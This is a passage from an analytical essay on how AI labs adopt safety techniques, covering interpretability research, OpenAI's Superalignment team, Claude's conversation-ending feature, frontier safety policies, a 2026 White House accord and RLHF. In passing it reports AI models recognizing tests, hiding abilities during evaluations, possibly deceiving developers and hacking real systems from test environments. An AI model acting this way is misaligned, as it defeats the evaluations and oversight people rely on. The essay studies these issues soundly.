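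One reply is that basic research is supposed to come before its uses. If Anthropic had waited for a model to start recognizing tests before hiring people who could work with internals, it would have had nobody ready for the audit. Cohen and his coauthors likewise thought that pure research should keep the conditions of an organized anarchy. According to Google DeepMind's essay, Lindsey finds practical tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not much help in reaching it. Researchers on one project he supervised spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. They eventually found a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to the character, and only then turned to practical questions, such as whether strengthening that direction makes a model harder to jailbreak.

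Even autoencoders have led to some discoveries. Researchers using them came across features that respond to people and things the model has learned facts about. By changing these features, they could make a model produce made-up facts about something unfamiliar, or answer that it didn't know about something it had learned about. Nobody had asked for this result, but it bears directly on why models hallucinate.

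Google DeepMind accepts that curiosity can produce insights, and does not rule out that more ambitious interpretability will succeed with time. Its objection is that such work can give researchers too little feedback. In roughly the first six months of its work on autoencoders, the team improved them on technical measures but learned little about whether they could do what it hoped. It now gives exploratory work a fixed period, ideally two weeks, and then looks for a practical prediction to test. The team concedes that Lindsey's group has good reasons to work more loosely. That group has early access to new models and to data that outsiders never see, so almost anything it examines may be new.

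The reply from basic research is a convincing defense of keeping a varied stock of techniques, but a weaker defense of how much the field put into this one. Linear probes were already familiar, and comparing the technique with them needed only a few thousand prompts and a small model. Researchers could have done this much earlier without giving up any of their longer-term aims. They would then have had more time for neglected topics, including the model organisms that interpretability researchers now rely on to test whether their tools work.

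## Who is present when the decision is made

Jack Lindsey's team could steer Claude Sonnet 4.5 during its audit because the team already worked at Anthropic and had time. In the garbage can model, both conditions are partly accidental because participation is fluid, meaning that who comes to a meeting depends partly on what else they have to do that week.

As a result, the same problem can lead to different remedies. Suppose testers report that a new model encourages users' delusions, and a few staff meet to discuss it. Someone who builds evaluations will probably propose a new test, a product designer a setting or a warning, and an interpretability researcher a probe on the model's activations. If a deadline keeps the researcher away, probes may never come up, and the minutes won't show that the lab overlooked them. Any of the three remedies could be reasonable, but the theory predicts that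 the choice will depend more on who came than it would if the lab had compared all three.

### Know-how, access and energy

People can affect such a decision through know-how, access or energy. Know-how is practical knowledge of making a technique work, much of which never appears in papers. Access means taking part in the decision, or at least being listened to by the person who makes it. Energy, in the 1972 article's sense, is the attention someone can give the matter, and in an AI lab it also includes staff and computing power. An intern may understand a technique better than anyone else in the company but never meet the executive who approves launches. That executive can take part in any decision but may have only ten minutes for each.

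Sometimes very few people have a formal say in deployment decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 assessment, quotes OpenAI's policy on severe risks. Under that policy, an internal safety group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or their designee makes the final decision on deployment. The same person is responsible for providing the resources to carry out the policy. A researcher outside the safety group therefore has to persuade one of its members or someone close to the chief executive.

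It is harder to see from outside how much energy people give to a decision. *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an organization can have only a few real priorities and that a project needs an owner with the chief executive's clear backing. Researchers and middle managers at AI companies had told the author that making a lab reliable enough to follow its own safety plan was important, but they seemed to feel less urgency about it. The argument rests on the author's experience of trying to change organizations, which the author admits may not persuade others.

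### What ethics staff in technology companies report

Most research on how individuals get safeguards into products concerns staff who work on fairness, transparency and privacy at technology companies. These staff work on different problems from alignment researchers, but they too have to get safeguards into products that someone else controls.

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 26 people working on responsible AI at 19 organizations. Fourteen of them worked on their initiatives alone, and 11 did the work as volunteers, outside their official jobs, which sometimes hurt their careers. They most often described their employers as reactive, acting mainly in response to damaging press coverage. Some took advantage of this by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, found out about a problem.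 One took screenshots of a system's bad results and sent them to influential colleagues. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model that was about to go into use.

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, conducted 25 interviews, four of them with machine learning staff who had no ethics role. They call the ethics workers "ethics entrepreneurs", a term from a different theory that describes much the same activity as Kingdon's. Three things got in these workers' way:

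- **Launches.** Product managers controlled time and money, and resisted anything likely to delay a release.
- **Metrics.** Companies rewarded staff for moving numbers such as revenue or monthly users, while the benefits of ethics work were hard to measure. Engineers who were shown a fairness tool asked what score they had to reach, and often there was no answer.
- **Reorganizations.** Frequent changes of team broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on. One intern had three bosses in three months.

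Most of the methods that worked were ways of gaining access. One interviewee asked around to learn who had the most influence on a product team, then worked with its manager and an engineer to decide who needed to attend when he presented his results. Another rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. In Kingdon's terms, she coupled her solution to a problem the team already cared about. Ethics staff had better experiences when they joined a project at the design stage, but product teams often consulted them only after training the model.

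These studies are now several years old, and individual advocates may matter less than they did. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) covers 161 studies of industry practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. The earlier studies typically described improvised work by individual advocates. Studies from 2023 on more often describe dedicated jobs and regular procedures, so that a test no longer depends on a volunteer's enthusiasm. At some companies, good documentation now counts toward an employee's performance targets.

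Access and energy remain scarce, however. Companies often give this work a lower priority than other AI development, according to more than 120 of the studies. Even the people assigned to it often lack the expertise to do it well, according to a similar number. For example, some practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding what each one meant.

The evidence is mainly what practitioners tell researchers. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. People who do this work may exaggerate both the obstacles and their own influence. Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company.

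No published interview study appears to follow a safety technique into a launch at a frontier lab. The nearest recent one, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, mainly about the automation of AI research. Seven worked at frontier companies and four had left such companies. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. If they are right, fewer people will take part in some important decisions, because a model that is never released to the public may never go through a launch review or be used by outsiders.

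### Entrepreneurs in government

Political scientists have long studied policy entrepreneurs, and Cairney reviews their findings in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (2018). Successful entrepreneurs tell a story that makes a problem matter to their audience, have a solution ready, as Kingdon described, and adapt to the opportunity or help to create it. Cairney adds that simply giving officials more evidence can backfire, because they already have more information than they can use.

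Kingdon compared people who promote policies to surfers waiting for a wave, but later studies found that individuals can do more in smaller settings, where Cairney suggests they sometimes create the opportunity themselves. Examples include a $100,000 emergency management policy in a Canadian municipality and London's congestion charge, where the mayor both framed the problem and was the person the solution had to persuade. In Texas schools policy, the same key people were involved in all the streams, so the streams were hardly separate. Cairney describes the research on this point as patchy.

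A lab is probably more like a city government than like Congress in that a few executives can decide whether to launch. A well-placed researcher should therefore have more influence there than the policy entrepreneurs Kingdon studied had in Washington. But studies of government probably overstate what entrepreneurs can do. Scholars who start from a policy that passed can usually find someone who pushed for it, and they less often study equally persistent people whose proposals failed.

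Entrepreneurs whose proposal fails in one venue can take it to a more sympathetic one. Political scientists call this venue shopping, and it takes a lot of effort. Cairney described how a ban on smoking in public places became a public health matter, which the Scottish Parliament could decide. He expected many similar shifts but didn't see another in the next ten years. AI researchers can change venue more easily, by joining a rival company.

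### What happened to the Superalignment team's research

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the company's Superalignment team from its start in July 2023. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI then told the remaining 25 or so members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them.

For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people who knew the team's work. They said that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips, although the team never came close to using the 20 percent it was promised. Nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20 percent in each of four years, 5 percent a year, or very little until the last year.

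According to these sources, Sutskever was the only member with enough political capital to win arguments over computing power. As a board member, he voted to fire Sam Altman in November 2023. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever never came back to work. Five sources said the team had more trouble getting computing power after that, while another said it had had trouble from the beginning. If the five are right, the team kept its know-how but lost energy because it had lost access. But other things also changed that November, and OpenAI's leaders may have cared less about the team's subject. When Leike left, Altman and Greg Brockman described an approach that put much more weight on testing current models than on theories about controlling future ones.

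Loss of access can also drive people out, and the lab then loses their know-how. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities for "quite some time" (Fortune, 2024). A commenter on the LessWrong post *Irresponsible companies can be made of responsible employees* claimed that most people who left OpenAI over extinction risk felt sidelined or unhappy and chose to go.

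Gizmodo's *OpenAI reportedly dissolves its existential AI risk team* (2024), citing Wired, says that OpenAI absorbed the team's work into its other research and put John Schulman, a cofounder, in charge of research on the risks of more powerful models. Schulman left in August. By then, only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on long-term safety at OpenAI remained, according to an estimate that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, gave Goldman for *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). He said some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work.

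The team's lines of research fared differently. In its first paper, the team tested whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI details automated approach to supervising AI models*, December 14, 2023). It had a small model label examples, trained a larger model on those imperfect labels, and measured how much of its ability the larger model showed. When supervised by a model at about the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. This line of research largely moved with the researchers. Leike joined Anthropic before the end of May and said he would work on it there, among other subjects. Collin Burns, the paper's lead author, had also left OpenAI by August.

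OpenAI continued to work on models that criticize other models' answers. In June 2024 it presented CriticGPT, which points out mistakes in ChatGPT's code to the people who rate answers for RLHF. Raters who had its help outperformed those without it 60 percent of the time, and OpenAI said it was starting to build similar critics into its rating process. The company also continued its research on sparse autoencoders. It published a large study applying them to GPT-4 in June 2024, and in 2025 its researchers used them to investigate why training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer can make it misbehave more widely.

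A fourth line of research is harder to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs*, published on July 17, 2024, OpenAI reported that training strong models to write solutions that weaker models could easily check also made the solutions easier for people to check. Leike was a co-author, although he had left two months earlier, and two other co-authors, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Yuri Burda, were gone by late August. The work may already have been finished and waiting for publication, so the paper's date doesn't show that OpenAI kept the research going.

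The team's more ambitious ideas seem to have stalled even earlier. One of Kahn's sources said that a lack of computing power had held these ideas back while the team still existed. The ideas never became public, so outsiders can't judge what OpenAI lost.

Of these lines of research, critic models came closest to adoption, and most of the four dates are available for them. In 2022, OpenAI researchers, including Leike, showed that critiques written by a model help people notice flaws. They knew of the problem by then, because they had built the critics to help people supervise models whose work is hard to check. No crisis prompted the decision to use critics, and none was needed, because OpenAI was already paying people to rate answers and could add a critic to that process at any time. It began doing so about a month after Leike, the technique's best-known backer, left the company.

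This counts against a strong version of the claim that individuals matter. The critics had an immediate use in a process OpenAI already ran, and people who understood them still worked there. Training strong models with weak supervisors was meant for future systems, and no product depended on it. A technique with no present use probably relies more on a committed backer, but two lines of research from one team are weak evidence for a general rule.

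In September 2024, OpenAI announced a "mission alignment" team to promote its stated aim of benefiting all of humanity. It later disbanded that team too and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

### The feature that lets Claude end a conversation

On August 15, 2025, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 could end conversations in its consumer chat apps. The feature is for rare cases in which a user remains abusive or keeps asking for harmful material after Claude has tried several times to redirect the conversation. Claude may also end a chat when the user asks it to. The user can immediately start a new chat or edit an earlier message to continue the old one. Anthropic instructs Claude not to use the feature when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

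Anthropic developed the feature mainly out of concern for model welfare, because an AI system might have interests that matter morally. The company said it was highly uncertain whether Claude has such interests and was looking for inexpensive precautions in case it does.

Kyle Fish joined Anthropic in September 2024 as its first researcher working on model welfare. He also coauthored *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, a report published that November, which urged AI companies to acknowledge the issue, assess their systems and prepare policies. Anthropic included a welfare assessment in its tests of Claude Opus 4 before releasing the model in May 2025. In simulated conversations, the model tended to end harmful exchanges when it could.

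The four dates fit the garbage can reading fairly well:

1. The technique was usable by February 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot was already closing conversations that it "preferred" not to continue. Microsoft was trying to control an unruly product and gave no sign of concern for the chatbot's welfare.
2. Anthropic knew of the possible welfare problem by 2024 at the latest, since it had supported an early project on which the report was based.
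3. No scandal or deadline seems to have opened the decision. The welfare assessment in spring 2025 is the most likely occasion.
4. Fish is the most likely person to have carried the idea into the decision, and he had joined 11 months before the announcement. Anthropic's announcement does not say who proposed the feature.

Something like the feature might have existed without Fish. Microsoft had built one for other reasons, and Anthropic said its own version was also relevant to alignment and its safeguards against misuse. But Anthropic had offered Claude to the public since 2023 without the feature, and the reason it gave in 2025 came from the field Fish had been hired to work on. His arrival probably brought the feature forward and shaped its details, such as leaving the decision to Claude instead of an outside filter.

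The hire also resulted from Anthropic's existing interest in AI welfare. The company had supported research on it before Fish arrived, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said publicly in March 2025 that it was considering giving models a button to quit a job. If Fish had turned the position down, Anthropic could have hired someone else from the small group working on AI welfare, and that person might well have proposed the same thing. The case is therefore better evidence that a dedicated position matters than that Fish himself did. His know-how was probably his least important contribution, because closing a chat is technically simple. The position gave someone time to study the question and access to the tests Anthropic runs before a release.

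### What would count against the claim

Labs with different staff can adopt the same technique at about the same time, which is hard to explain if individuals decide what a lab adopts. Meta announced parental controls for its AI characters in October 2025, within weeks of OpenAI's release of similar controls. Public pressure over teenagers' use of chatbots explains the timing better than the presence of any one employee, though individuals could still have influenced what the controls did.

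Such coincidences are weaker evidence when the staff know one another. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarizes an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who studied the AI safety community in 2024. They found a close-knit network that had its own jargon and relied heavily on trust and reputation, and they warned that its members might come to think alike. People also move between labs, as Leike and Schulman did, and as several of the people behind RLHF had done earlier. In spring 2024 Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI all published work on large sparse autoencoders within about two months. The three groups followed one another's research, so this timing doesn't show that people are unimportant. The relevant unit may sometimes be a community that spans several companies.

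Departures and arrivals are a better test if they have nothing to do with the technique. If a backer leaves for family reasons and the lab then drops the technique, the backer probably mattered. Leike's departure is a poor test because he resigned over the same priorities that had left his team short of computing power. Those priorities could have caused both his resignation and the end of the research.

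The two lab cases rule out the simplest versions of the claim. Sutskever's team did not get its computing power despite his standing, so a prominent backer is not always enough. Microsoft's chatbot could end conversations even though no one there cited its welfare as a reason, so adoption does not always require a backer with that motive.

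## Occasions for decision: how frontier safety policies spread

Someone with a technique ready still needs an occasion to propose it. Some occasions recur because a lab reviews each major model before launch and revises its written policies every year or so. Others come from outside, when a government invites chief executives to a summit, a legislature passes a law or an official sets a deadline. Kingdon saw a similar difference in Washington, where some policy windows open on schedule because a law is due for renewal and others open without warning.

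People whose proposal fails at a recurring occasion can try again at the next one. For example, a researcher whose test wasn't ready for one model can offer it for the next. An imposed occasion may never return, so a proposal that isn't finished in time may not get another chance. The two kinds of occasion also involve different people. Testers and product managers take part in launch reviews, while summits mostly involve chief executives, lawyers and policy staff, who tend to know less about how a technique works and care more about whether the company can safely sign a commitment.

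### Why a deadline favors an existing draft

A deadline sets when an organization has to produce something, but often leaves open what it produces. Suppose a government asks a lab to publish a safety policy within eight weeks, and that writing one from scratch would take seven months, adapting another company's would take six weeks, and reissuing the lab's own would take a few days. The lab's staff can't write one from scratch, even if that would give the best policy. If the government allows nine months, all three options are open, and using an existing policy only saves time.

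A draft can also influence what officials request, whether or not it is good. Officials need some way to tell whether companies have complied, and they can use an existing document as a model. Deadlines probably encourage vague wording, because lawyers and security teams can dispute any precise promise, and disputes take time.

### From an evaluator's idea to an official heading

A frontier safety policy is a lab's published statement of which model capabilities require which safeguards. In its full form it works as follows:

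1. The lab names a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon.
2. It sets a threshold for that capability.
3. It tests its models at stated times to see whether they are close to the threshold.
4. If a model reaches the threshold, the lab applies stronger security and stronger limits on use.
5. If those safeguards aren't ready, it stops deployment or even development.

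METR introduced the concept of a frontier safety policy in 2023, according to its own comparison of these policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR was then called ARC Evals and was part of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. Earlier that year it had tested GPT-4 and Claude for the ability to copy themselves and acquire resources. Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on September 19, 2023.

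ARC Evals produced evaluations, and a frontier safety policy gives evaluations a use by attaching consequences to their results. This resembles the payroll computer in the 1972 article. But the team had taken up testing because it feared dangerous models, so its solution and its problem were connected from the start.

The British government had announced in June 2023 that it would host a summit on AI safety. Before the summit met at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, the government asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies. Anthropic's was only a few weeks old. In late October the government also published a guide to good practice, and one of its nine headings was "responsible capability scaling". Within about five weeks of Anthropic publishing its policy, other companies were expected to address the same subject. OpenAI did not yet have such a policy, but said it was developing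 one and published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on May 17, 2024, four days before companies made a joint pledge at the next summit, in Seoul.

The four dates look different for the first lab and for those that followed:

1. The technique was usable by September 2023.
2. All three labs had staff who worried about catastrophic risks well before then. Anthropic's founders had such worries when they started the company in 2021.
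3. The British request gave OpenAI an occasion, and the Seoul summit probably did the same for Google DeepMind. Anthropic acted before the British summit, although it knew the summit was coming.
4. ARC Evals carried the idea to the labs from outside. Its head, Beth Barnes, had previously worked at OpenAI. It is less clear who argued for the idea inside each company.

Anthropic's adoption therefore fits the ordinary picture fairly well, since the problem came first. The later adoptions fit the second picture better, because the solution already existed and the labs needed something to publish by a date set by others.

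### The Seoul deadline

Sixteen companies agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to publish frontier safety policies before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three policies. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in early February 2025, just before the summit. Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft by then, missed its own deadline for a final version, and released that version in August 2025. By December 2025 METR's list had grown to twelve policies, and at least eight of the twenty companies still had none on it.

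By the time the deadline arrived, attention had shifted away from safety. France called its event the AI Action Summit and gave much more room to investment and the use of AI than the British had. A new proposal for safety policies would probably have made little progress there, but companies had accepted the deadline when interest in safety was higher, and several still met it. Kingdon's windows close quickly, and a deadline agreed while one is open can still prompt action after it closes.

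The companies had almost nine months, long enough to write a policy from scratch, so lack of time can't fully explain why their policies look alike. The Seoul commitments had already specified the main parts, including risk thresholds and a promise not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Companies also imitate one another for reasons unrelated to deadlines.

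### What the labs copied and what they left vague

METR's comparison identifies nine common elements and records which of the twelve policies contain each.

| Element | Policies | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | None |
| Accountability, such as board or outside oversight | 12 | None |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | None |
| Protection of model weights from theft | 11 | Naver |
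| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Stated timing of tests | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests that draw out a model's full ability | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

(Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it.)

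Two of the elements found in every policy are easy to promise, because METR counts them as present if a company says it intends to set up oversight or update the policy. Protecting weights is expensive, but companies have a commercial reason to do it anyway. Fewer policies include the elements that could force a company to give up a product. The format therefore spread more widely than the commitment to stop, which was part of both the original idea and the Seoul pledge.

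The table also makes the policies look more alike than they are, because two companies can both have a threshold and mean different things by it. Anthropic's threshold for weapons of mass destruction is met if a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds. OpenAI's is met if a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021. Microsoft's refers to "meaningful uplift". The definitions don't state how large an effect is significant or meaningful, so the lab has to decide once it has the test results, possibly with a launch waiting. Amazon promises "appropriate safeguards", and xAI describes procedures that it "may utilize".

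Some of this vagueness is defensible. Microsoft argues that qualitative thresholds give it useful flexibility while understanding of the risks is still developing. Magic and xAI rely more on benchmark scores, which are easier to check, but a score on a set of questions is only a rough guide to what a criminal could do with a model.

The policies also apply the format to different problems. Most cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, but Cohere's covers malware, child sexual exploitation and insecure code, and Nvidia's includes unlawful discrimination. These harms are very different from the catastrophes ARC Evals designed the format for. Piross considered it strong evidence of an instrument constituency when people keep a tool but change the problem it is meant to solve. Here it's only partial evidence, because companies that had to publish something may have used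 the format without being committed to it.

### Revisions after the summits

Every policy provides for its own revision, so each lab has recurring chances to change the promises it made under outside pressure. The three leading labs have made some changes that tightened their policies and others that loosened them.

OpenAI published the second version of its framework in April 2025. It added risks to study further, such as models that hide their abilities during tests, and reduced its four risk levels to two, "High" and "Critical". It also stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk because it considered its other rules, including the Model Spec, a better place to deal with it. This version also introduced the clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements after a rival's release, provided it first confirms that the risks have really changed, announces the adjustment publicly,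 and keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

**Google DeepMind** revised its framework in February 2025, just before the Paris summit, and again in September. The first revision recommended a level of security for each threshold and discussed models that might deceive their developers. But Google DeepMind wrote in it that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The second revision added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own list, and extended safety reviews to some large-scale uses of models inside the company.

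In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced state weapons programs. In May, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the security standard it would apply to the model, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The timing suggests that Anthropic may have adjusted the standard to what it could achieve, although defending against a trusted employee with broad access is also unusually hard.

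In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version and gave up its promise to stop training more capable models whenever it could not ensure adequate safeguards in advance. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and has promised regular public risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. It argued that test results had been less clear than it had hoped, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company could not meet the strictest requirements by itself. It also saw little benefit in stopping while competitors continued.

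One explanation for these changes is that the labs learned from experience. In 2023 nobody had much experience of testing for dangerous capabilities, and some early thresholds were bound to need correction. Learning accounts well for the new categories and sharper definitions, but less well for the clauses about rivals, which concern competition rather than what the tests can measure. All three labs eventually made at least some of their safeguards conditional on what others do. When they made the original commitments, the capabilities in question were mostly hypothetical, so the commitments required little of them. The labs seem not to have known how much they would give up to keep these commitments until their models approached the thresholds.

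Laws have since begun to require developers to revisit their safety policies on a schedule. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes California's Senate Bill 53, under which a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The developer must also review the framework every year and publish a justification for any material change, but it can choose its own thresholds. The European Union's code of practice is stricter, requiring companies that sign it to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached.

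### The White House accord

The US government tried several times in 2026 to create its own occasion for decision. In June, President Trump ordered officials to develop a way for the government to review frontier models. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the companies had agreed to a voluntary framework, which the administration did not plan to publish. Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, wrote that by early September officials were considering two designs for an industry-run AI regulator, and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had reportedly called Trump about the proposal.

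The accord that followed took about a week to put together. It began when Zuckerberg spoke with the House speaker, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, as Gold (2026) first reported in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and circulated a draft before a White House lunch on September 29. Huang gathered support, and he and administration officials reportedly helped shape the text. The account comes from unnamed sources, but two news organizations reached it separately.

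Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, signed the accord. Representatives of Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch but did not sign. The one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Companies are to adopt internal controls, give staff the authority to oversee them, have an independent auditor assess whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to read the auditor's reports. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", contained no penalties or dates.

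The dates came in December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has agreed that by December 31 it will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to hold a meeting of the board committee. The commitments are still voluntary, and no date has been set for an auditor to finish an audit. The companies are also due to hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards the auditors would presumably check. This order makes sense if the aim is to show progress quickly, since a company can sign a contract faster than it can agree on a standard.

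### Where the remedies came from

None of the accord's remedies was new. METR, whose comparison includes all six signatories, found some form of internal or external oversight in every policy. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, also noted that the companies already did some of these things or had promised to.

Researchers had been developing the same remedies in more detail. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) considered what internal auditors should examine and whether a company should employ them directly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) argued that outside audits should cover a company's security and decision-making as well as individual models. It proposed graded "AI Assurance Levels" to make clear what an audit can and cannot establish, and warned that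 the world would need many more auditors and credible oversight of them. The accord's published terms don't settle these questions, and its four-week deadline for hiring leaves little time to train anyone new.

Congress also had a draft. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill for federal oversight of frontier AI with "Independent Evaluation" in its full title, is dated the morning of July 22, the day after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. The bill's drafters must have done most of their work before the incident made the subject urgent.

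There is no evidence that Zuckerberg drew on any of these proposals. A simpler source may be corporate finance. Public companies in the United States already have internal controls over their accounts, internal audit staff, an external auditor and an audit committee of the board. The accord has almost exactly this structure, and several of the people at the lunch ran public companies. If they borrowed it from there, their existing knowledge influenced the remedy more than AI research did. However, financial auditing relies on detailed accounting standards and legal penalties, which the accord lacks.

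These remedies were attached to the problem of AI models breaking into real systems. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a flood of such incidents, and calls from developers to slow down, as the background to the meeting. The accord also gives overseers the task of preventing models from hacking. Outside auditors could help by checking whether test environments are really cut off from the internet. But Anthropic's incidents arose partly from a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner, so bringing in another company does not guarantee that such incidents will be prevented.

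The remedies fit another problem better. On the day of the lunch, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the Hugging Face incident. A board committee that receives reports directly from auditors is designed for this situation. Zuckerberg had circulated his draft before the report came out, so the fit was probably luck.

The accord also solved a problem for its signatories, who faced demands for much stronger action. Duball calls it a stopgap while Congress is at an impasse and Trump opposes legislation. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research center at Harvard, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. The text leaves room for later laws. It is still unclear whether the accord makes such laws more likely, by creating auditors and standards that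 a law could adopt, or less likely, by relieving the pressure for them. As of early December, the six companies had promised to adopt these remedies, and the deadline for hiring auditors was still weeks away.

### When scandals did not set the agenda

Earlier US policy on AI offers little support for the idea that incidents drive policy, though the accord looks like a clear case of it. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) used Kingdon's framework to analyze 63 federal documents on AI from 2016 to 2020. Schiff read about 2,300 pages and recorded which problems, solutions and events each paragraph mentioned.

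Nearly 96 percent of the focusing events in these documents were what Schiff calls "traditional" ones, such as technical advances, military competition and the adoption of AI by industry. Forty documents mentioned at least one of these. Only ten mentioned a protest, scandal or disaster, although the period had many scandals, including wrongful arrests, sexist hiring software and crashes of self-driving cars. Schiff's definition of "focusing event" is broader than that of most scholars, who reserve the term for something sudden and usually harmful.

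This is partly because many of the documents were responses to executive orders. Agencies had to produce a strategy whether or not anything had gone wrong, and they mostly proposed familiar measures such as research funding, training and access to data. Schiff also suggests that ethical concerns became concrete proposals more easily when a technical fix seemed available, as with privacy. Broader aims such as reducing inequality had no comparable fix and may have clashed with what officials considered acceptable. By this reasoning, the hacking incidents of 2026 were easier to turn into policy than the earlier scandals because they were a security problem, which governments already regard as their business, and a familiar remedy was available.

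The evidence for the two periods also differs in kind. Schiff, who did all the coding alone, studied mainly what executive agencies wrote. That excludes hearings, lobbying and private meetings, and Schiff notes that scandals may have influenced legislators or public opinion in ways the documents don't show. The account of how the 2026 accord originated comes from journalists with sources close to the negotiations. The accord's published page doesn't mention the conversation at the state dinner.

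## How training on human feedback went from research to product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began as research on teaching AI systems goals that nobody could write down, and by the end of 2022 OpenAI was using it to train ChatGPT. Its history is easier to trace than most because OpenAI published papers along the way and Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work, later described how the project developed. The method changed fairly little in those years, but its backers applied it to one problem after another.

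### How RLHF works

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had learned only to continue text, so it often failed to do what people asked. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike gave the example of asking GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. The model might bring up gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it was predicting what would come next on a web page.

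In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into a family of models called InstructGPT.

1. They hired about 40 contractors, or labelers, who wrote good answers to requests. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these demonstrations, using about 13,000 requests.
2. For about 33,000 requests, labelers ranked between four and nine answers that models had written.
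3. The researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings by giving each answer a score.
4. The model from step 1 answered about 31,000 requests without any labelers. The reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the first model towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

The reward model learns from pairs of answers. If a labeler preferred answer A to answer B for a request x, and r is the reward model's score, the loss for that pair is

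loss = −log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If A scores one point more than B, the reward model gives a 73 percent chance that the labeler prefers A. The loss is then 0.31 if the labeler did prefer A and 1.31 if the labeler preferred B, so training corrects the scores more strongly after a wrong prediction. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 such pairs, which makes it a cheap way to collect comparisons.

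In the last step, the model tries to maximize

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)].

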